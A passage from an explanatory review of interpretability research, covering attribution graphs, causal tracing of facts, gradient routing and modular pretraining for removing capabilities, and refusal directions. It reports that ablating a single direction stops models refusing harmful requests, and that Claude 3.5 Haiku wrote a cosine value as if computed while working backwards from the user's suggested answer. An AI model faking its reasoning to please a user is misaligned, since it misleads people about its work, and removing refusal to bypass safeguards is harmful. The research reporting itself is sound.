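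On subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and about 500 explained most of Gemma 2 2B's. Explaining half took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison favours features in two ways. First, an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron, and the models did much worse without the residual-stream errors. Second, Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of an activation as a neuron, whether or not it followed a nonlinearity. Arora and colleagues later closed most of the gap by using only the activations inside the MLP.

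The feature circuits are most useful when a person reads them. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", Marks and colleagues found two pathways. In one, features that detect the subject's number directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the end of the relative clause help carry the number past "the teacher" to the verb. Gemma also has features that track a noun phrase's number until the phrase ends. Much of the same circuit handles agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". But to keep the circuits small enough to label by hand, the researchers chose circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

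They also used a circuit to repair a classifier trained to predict people's professions from data in which gender always predicted profession. Ablating the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession made the classifier generalise better, without new data to separate gender from profession.

### Transcoders

It is hard to trace how one SAE feature affects another through an MLP, because each feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and so the effect changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) replaces the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer in which few features are active. The transcoder is trained to produce the MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives. The connection between two transcoder features then has a fixed weight that does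 not change with the input. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

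a(k) = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) x(k))

ŷ(i) = W_dec(1→i) a(1) + W_dec(2→i) a(2) + … + W_dec(i→i) a(i)

Here x(k) is the residual stream that enters the MLP at layer k, a(k) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(i) approximates the MLP's output at layer i. Training penalises both the error in ŷ and the number of active features.

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to shorten circuits. Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version used only features in the first layer. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

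### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

A replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs in place of all the MLP outputs. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

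A replacement whose output differs from the original's so often cannot be used directly to explain it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that keep activations at a standard size, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

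With these parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is simple to calculate:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied. Suppose a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 connects to a "Texas" feature with a weight of 0.5, a "state" feature with an activation of 2 connects to it with a weight of 0.3, and an error node contributes −0.4. The sum is 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 2.2. If the Texas feature's threshold is 1, it is active with strength 2.2, and the researcher knows how much each source contributed.

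An attribution graph shows all the active features, input tokens, error nodes and likely outputs for one prompt, with the edges between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune those with little influence on the output.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin" with 98% probability. The researchers grouped the features in the graph by hand. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, with some help from "state" features, and the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both promote "Austin", directly and through a "say Austin" group. Alongside this two-step route, a direct edge runs from "Dallas"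 to "say Austin".

When the researchers then inhibited the "Dallas" group in the original model, the "Texas" group weakened but "say a capital" stayed largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals, mainly Albany and Sacramento. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model output words that were not capitals.

For a more specific test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features taken from similar prompts about other places:

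| Features put in place of Texas | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% |

These changes in the answer are the best evidence for the two-step account. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention method guarantees some of them. The interventions also required unnaturally strong activations, twice the normal level for California and Georgia and eight times for the other three.

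Graphs can also show researchers that their expectations were wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model can plan a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, though they had expected it to choose one on reaching the end of the line. In a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there raised the probability of "habit" as the final word from 19% to 95%. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

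In another case, a user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to fit. A feature for 0.8 would have been active whether the model had calculated the number or worked backwards to it, so the connections between features show which it did.

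### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases are therefore a selected sample, which shows that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. The method works badly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on long chains of reasoning and on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

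Frozen attention is probably the most serious omission. The graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that token. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature on option B, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The same problem would affect the 2022 circuit, since its crucial step is turning the name movers' attention away from "John". An attribution graph would show "Mary" moving to the output but leave out most of the reason it was "Mary" that moved.

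Graphs also need a lot of simplification to be readable. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues score graphs by how much of the input to important nodes comes from features rather than errors. They call this score completeness, and unlike the circuit score of the same name, higher is better. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default graph of 55 nodes 0.70, and one of 27 nodes 0.58.

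Grouping features also requires judgement. Twelve prompts led Claude 3.5 Haiku to say "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, so the researchers have to group related features by hand to find a common mechanism. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to images and text in Google's Gemma 3 4B, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

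Finally, the replacement model may work differently from the original. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation in the original model, which is good enough for choosing experiments. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the results had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged further with each layer.

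Cross-layer transcoders can also hide steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoder can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same output, and the usual sparsity penalties encourage this. The paper also reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. This kind of error therefore casts more doubt on the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" than on the Texas step, which the swap experiments support.

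### Replications and later work

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. In its opening part, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that attribution graphs, like SAEs, are mainly a source of hypotheses. On this view, a method that works on only a quarter of prompts is still useful, as long as researchers then test the hypotheses with interventions.

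By then several groups had reimplemented the method on small open models and obtained graphs that were generally sensible but had parts they could not interpret. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site. The review also reports that cross-layer transcoders beat single-layer ones, though not dramatically, so researchers worried that cross-layer transcoders hide steps can use single-layer ones with a moderate loss in performance. It recommends training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning. Open tools have continued to appear, including *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders.

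The reviewers acknowledge that a graph of one prompt, which they call an execution trace, can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Transcoders can also break up the geometry of a representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, while the graphs show separate lookup features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

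Ameisen and colleagues had already moved partly beyond single prompts by examining the fixed weights between features. For addition, they used 10,000 problems and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. The approach works less well across all text, because many features with large weights between them are never active together, so those connections have no effect.

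There has been more progress on attention. Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates* describes a study of 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. When the user first announces a harmful purpose, accuracy drops to 48.1%. The researchers traced the drop to pairs of features. Features that detect harm affect the keys at the answer options, a refusal feature affects the query at the end, and together they reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Methods that freeze attention can't produce this kind of explanation, though the researchers had a narrow behaviour and a clear hypothesis to work with.

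The two largest interpretability teams have nevertheless moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's shift towards work that could help AI safety within 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of bad behaviour. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgency, so Anthropic's decision is a weak argument against circuits.

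Some newer tools look for intermediate steps without building a graph. Anthropic's Jacobian lens applies one linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there, and an improved version from October 2026 finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Such a lens could show, with much less work than a graph requires, that a model represented "Texas" before answering "Austin". It would not trace how "Texas" affected later steps, so a researcher would still have to intervene to find out whether the answer depended on it.

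## The case for regions that span several layers

Attribution graphs do not satisfactorily explain the model's behaviour on most prompts. Researchers can look for better units, or they can accept a coarser answer and locate a capability in a region of the network, either a block of neighbouring layers or a scattered subnetwork, even if nobody can name each part inside it. If training has spread a capability over many weights that work only in combination, a region describes its location accurately, and a short list of features would be misleading. Researchers can test this by removing the region, which should remove the capability and leave the model's other abilities intact.

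### Tracing facts to the middle layers

The best-known search for such a region concerns facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every activation.
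2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third is that activation's indirect effect.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15, about a third of the way through the model, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

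Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs add remembered properties of the subject to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the total to the last token. They conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store any fact. On that view, the natural unit is the block of layers. To test this, they developed ROME, which writes a new fact into a single MLP with a rank-one change to its second matrix. On one benchmark the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so being able to write a fact into a layer is weak evidence that the model kept the old fact there. ROME's advantage was that its edits carried over to paraphrases and left other facts unchanged.

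### Editing works almost anywhere

If tracing reveals where a model stores a fact, the same layer should be the best one to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They traced each fact, then used ROME to write in a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

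rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, scores 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, a stronger tracing effect was associated with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

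These figures somewhat exaggerate the mismatch, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer despite a noisy subject. The last of these tasks closely copies the set-up of causal tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

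Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a run of the model carries information, while editing shows where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. This counts against locating a fact in one layer, but it also means that researchers cannot infer from a successful edit which region held the fact.

The mismatch varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The layers with the strongest traces were nearly the same as the best layers to edit in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98), but matched them much less closely in Dream (0.33).

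### Whether a fact has one location

Recent work has weakened the case for locating a fact in a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. Broader differences in depth are more stable. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) traced a model's judgement of *whether* it knows a fact to about two thirds of the way through the layers. Meng and colleagues had found the facts themselves much earlier, about one third of the way through.

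Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for a minimal set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can answer. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they let only certain layers process Merkel's activations and gave the layers in between the activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need those layers in between.

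Across 2,000 prompts per model, the average path had 5.9 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the subject's initial vector as a step. Most paths ended in the early or early-middle layers. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer. Only 33.1% did in Llama, so about two thirds of its paths were unbroken runs of layers, despite the paper's title.

For about 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second path, which was longer and ended much deeper in the model. They don't know whether the model ever uses these paths when nobody intervenes. They propose that the need for several steps explains the mismatch Hase and colleagues found, because an edit can succeed at any step the subject's representation must pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

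Some recall does depend on a single neuron. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organisation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidates for 99% of 200 well-known entities were in layers 0 to 5. Multiplying the candidate's activation by a negative number selectively damaged recall for 131 of the 200. The researchers also replaced each entity's name with "X" and activated that entity's neuron at the same position. A correct answer then appeared among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

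The researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which inflates the 63.3% figure, and the evidence was weaker in the other six models. The neurons also seem to identify the subject more than they store facts about it, since the same neuron often responds to misspellings and translations of a name. One neuron could therefore give access to a subject while many later layers supply its properties.

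The relevant region may even depend on the question's format. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, trained masks to select a small set of attention heads and neurons for one fact in one format, such as open-ended or multiple-choice. The training favoured sets whose ablation prevented the correct answer in that format but preserved answers about the same fact in other formats and other facts in the same format. For countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, ablating these sets reduced accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, and on everything else by at most 8%.

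The search rewards specificity, so it shows that such subnetworks exist, but not that each contains everything the model uses for that fact. But evidence from training also suggests that access to a fact can depend on the format. Elhelo and colleagues followed OLMo 3 7B through 105 checkpoints and looked for facts that the model could already retrieve in one format. In 47.9% of the testable cases, the fact was still unavailable in a second format that the model could already handle. Deleting the subnetwork for open questions may therefore leave the fact available to someone who asks a multiple-choice question, or who lets the model reason before it answers.

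### Functional regions in trained models

A broad ability such as language might have a more stable location than a single fact. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) looked for such a location using a functional localiser, a neuroscience method for finding brain areas that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to a matched control. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They treated each entry of every layer's output as a unit, which gave 131,072 units in Llama 3 8B, and selected the 1% whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to non-words.

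Ablating these units severely impaired language in ten models. Mistral 7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but after the ablation it wrote "fool" repeatedly. Ablating an equal number of random units left the continuation intact. Ablating 0.125% of the units caused a large drop in scores on three language benchmarks (an effect size of 0.8, against 0.1 for random units). Similar localisers worked in only three of the ten models for reasoning and four for social inference.

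This is good evidence that the chosen units matter, but weaker evidence that they form a region *for language*. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that zeroing units can do harm unrelated to their importance. A model that writes gibberish would also fail almost any test. The random controls remove the same number of units, but may not disturb the residual stream to the same degree.

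Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using 46 tasks from four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons. They then replaced those neurons' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer and measured the model's accuracy on each of the other tasks.

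| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues report an overall drop of 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them. Formal reasoning inflates the within-domain figure because it supplies 20 of the 46 tasks, and so about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers that figure to about 19%, which is still far more than the drop across domains.

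The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but were largely different for each domain. Ablating those layers would damage every domain at once, so these regions are subnetworks rather than blocks of layers. Their boundaries are also loose, since the important neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

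Shared vocabulary could produce some of this pattern, since social tasks mention feelings and physical tasks mention materials. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed only a division between language and everything else. The study is therefore the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce functional regions.

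Depth still matters for some abilities. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) used symptom labels from the study of human language loss to classify the errors of damaged models. Problems with meaning and grammar came from damage to earlier layers than problems with fluency did.

### Building a region during training

Nothing in ordinary training forces a capability to stay in one place, so some researchers choose the place in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this in *Gradient Routing*. It changes which weights learn from which examples:

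1. Choose a region, such as 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and label some of the data that should train it.
2. Run the model on each example as usual, with the whole network taking part.
3. Calculate the gradients, which determine how training will adjust each weight.
4. Multiply the gradients at chosen activations by a mask that depends on the example. A 1 lets the gradient through, and a 0 blocks it.
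5. Update the weights with the masked gradients.
6. After training, ablate the region to remove the capability.

For an activation h and a mask m, the rule is

h′ = m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but passes no gradient back. In an invented example, two neurons have activations of 2 and 1 on a sentence about viruses, with gradients of 0.4 and −0.3. The mask (0, 1) leaves the activations unchanged but turns the gradients into 0 and −0.3, so only the weights that feed the second neuron learn from the sentence. On other text the mask is (1, 1), and the weights that feed both neurons learn.

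Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

Cloud and colleagues then trained a language model with 303 million parameters, and routed the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this spread absorption (unrelated to feature absorption in SAEs). They propose that the routed examples create features in the region that also help on related text. Those features reduce the model's error on that text, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the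 network to learn the same thing.

Absorption matters because labels are rarely complete. When developers filter dangerous text out of the training data, the model still learns from any they failed to label. In a test on a model with 28 million parameters, researchers tried to remove knowledge of stories about forests and trees. When some of those stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, though it also made the model worse at other stories. When every story was labelled, filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining.

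Cloud and colleagues took their largest language model, which had 700 million parameters, and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 640 neurons. Ablating those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by even more, 1.94, on general text. The effect became selective for virology only after the researchers fine-tuned the ablated model briefly on general text, then tried to restore its virology knowledge by retraining it on two examples. The loss was then still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on general text. So the region did hold something specific to virology, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on it.

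*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter variant called selective gradient masking. When the model learns from dangerous material, only the weights that developers have marked as removable can change.

### Modular pretraining

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic tested a related method at a larger scale in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. For each sensitive subject, they add a module, which is a small group of extra neurons in every MLP. On virology text, the model uses both its general weights and its virology module, but training often freezes the general weights so that the module learns most of the material. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work well with or without it. Deleting a module should then remove its subject without the damage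 that Cloud and colleagues had to repair.

The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as never training on that subject. The removal withstood attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, unlike removal by a method applied to an already trained model. Performance on general text stayed close to that of a model trained on everything.

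Roland and colleagues repeated the test with virology in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model of the same size needed to reach the same loss. By this measure, removing the module set larger models back further on virology, although they still performed better on it in absolute terms than smaller models did.

Training LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) on top of a filtered model worked about as well as the modules in the main tests. The modules did better when several were active at once and when half the data had no labels. The method is still preliminary. Anthropic has not used it in a production model, and nobody has yet worked out how to make such a model follow instructions.

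These experiments show that developers can make a region hold a capability, but not that ordinary training produces such regions. The effort needed to isolate a capability suggests that developers shouldn't assume it does. Cloud and colleagues cite work in which models relearned a concept very quickly after researchers pruned the neurons that seemed to carry it. For models trained in the ordinary way, the case for regions has to rest on evidence like that of Han and colleagues.

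### Where without how

The main objection to regions is that they show where a capability is but not how it works. A region for arithmetic, for example, would not show whether a model had calculated a cosine or worked backwards to it, and removing the region would disable both processes. The two differ in the steps inside the region, many of which happen in nonlinear components.

Cloud and colleagues reply that developers do not need to understand a network fully if they can control a few properties that matter for safety. Suppose a company wants to give virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. It needs to know that deleting the module removes the knowledge, that the model still does everything else well, and that a user cannot easily train the knowledge back in. The company can test all three without identifying individual features. It could also monitor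 the module's activity to detect when the model uses that knowledge.

The reply is convincing for bodies of knowledge that developers can label in advance, but less so where a dangerous capability shares most of its parts with a useful one. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one of two entangled capabilities may unavoidably harm the other, and much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. They also mention deception as a capacity developers might want to control, but deception has no distinctive vocabulary, and their language-model experiments all use keywords to choose which data to route.

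## Is a concept one direction or a region of activation space?

Virology modules and language subnetworks are regions of the network, but a concept might also occupy a region of *activation space*. A single dot product measures all of a concept that is one direction, but only part of one that is a plane, a curve or a cluster with its own local structure.

### Refusal

Refusal used to be the standard example of a behaviour with a single direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied many open chat models and found in each one a difference-of-means direction that was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

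This shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not that it is the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by optimisation instead of comparing averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole cones of directions that affect refusal. A concept cone contains every combination

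r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another. The λs cannot be negative because −b₁ would weaken refusal where b₁ strengthens it. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the effect became weaker and less even as the dimensions increased. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

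Five perpendicular directions could still be five ways into one mechanism. Suppose r and v are perpendicular and each has length 1. Removing v from an activation h does not change the reading along r:

r · [h − (h · v)v] = r · h − (h · v)(r · v) = r · h

The last step works because r · v = 0, but only at the layer where the removal happens. Suppose h has a reading of 2 along r and 3 along v, and a neuron in the next layer adds half of any positive reading along v to the reading along r. The reading along r then rises to 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. If a researcher removes v first, the neuron adds nothing and the reading along r stays at 2. Removing v therefore lowers the later reading along r, even though the two directions are at right angles.

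Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B made later layers express the other less strongly. They therefore proposed a stricter standard than perpendicularity, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to this standard, and their effects added together, which suggests that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

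Optimisation can find directions that change a model's behaviour under intervention but play no part when the model runs normally. The researchers partly addressed this concern by showing that changing a prompt's text can alter how strongly the activations express one of the new directions. They also concede that they trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

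In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse more harmful requests and compared its activations before and after. They fitted a matrix and a constant offset that approximately turn the old activations into the new ones, then split the change made by the matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones had narrower meanings, such as hypothetical stories or role-playing, and some of them strengthened or weakened the largest. In the first ten layers, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change, and the number of directions needed to account for it peaked around layer 20.

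This method finds only what fine-tuning added or strengthened, so it would miss anything about harmfulness that the model already represented. Even so, it suggests that a difference of means can look like *the* refusal direction because averaging over many kinds of request combines their separate directions into one vector.

### Days of the week on a circle

Each of the several refusal directions is still a single scale, and the model can be higher or lower on it. Some concepts have a shape that no single scale can capture. Suppose the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). On the horizontal axis alone, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. Tilting the axis slightly separates the days but puts them in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. With two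 axes, moving forward two days is the same rotation of about 103 degrees from any day, and Sunday leads back to Monday.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a concept like this counts as truly multi-dimensional. The concept must be irreducible, meaning that no shift or rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they can vary independently, and dog breeds are reducible because a token names only one at a time. The two coordinates of a point on a unit circle are irreducible because they constrain each other. If the first is 1, for example, the second must be 0.

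They searched for such concepts by grouping SAE features with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. Each circle lies in a plane, so the representation is still linear in the sense that a few directions span it.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar prompts about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers then fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle, moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position in that plane, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing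 the entire activation. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the position's angle.

The test is demanding because it averages away everything outside the plane. It shows that the plane is enough for the model to identify the day named in the prompt, but not that the model finds the answer by rotating. GPT-2 also has the circles but gets only 8 of the 49 prompts right.

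### Whether anything lies between the days

If a model places the seven days of the week on a circle, the points between them could represent times between one day and the next. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B and found little support for it.

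They first fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations around it at constant speed. When they did this at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day's average and changed quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but they intervened at layer 28, after which few layers remain to turn an intermediate value into one day or another.

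The gaps between weekdays on the circle don't seem to represent the time of day. Across prompts such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the weekday plane. Changing the hour shifted activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted activations about as much as the hour did. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

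The gaps also don't represent uncertainty. On prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved from one of the days straight towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it. When the two days were evenly balanced, activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when there was no uncertainty about the day. Activations from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. The preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together, and after the researchers subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

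These results are stronger evidence against a continuous ring than against a shared plane. The seven lines from the centre are seven directions, and an activation's position along one seems to reflect how definite the day is. But a list of seven directions would omit that they lie in one plane in calendar order. The clusters could also be described as seven small regions of activation space. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that days are inherently separate, which may make them especially likely to form separate clusters.

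### Character counts on a curve

Counting gives a better test of a concept with many neighbouring values. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to know how many characters the current line already contains in order to predict the next line break, though it receives only tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.)

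When the team averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 had explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, but a good linear fit does not by itself show that the model stores the count along one direction.

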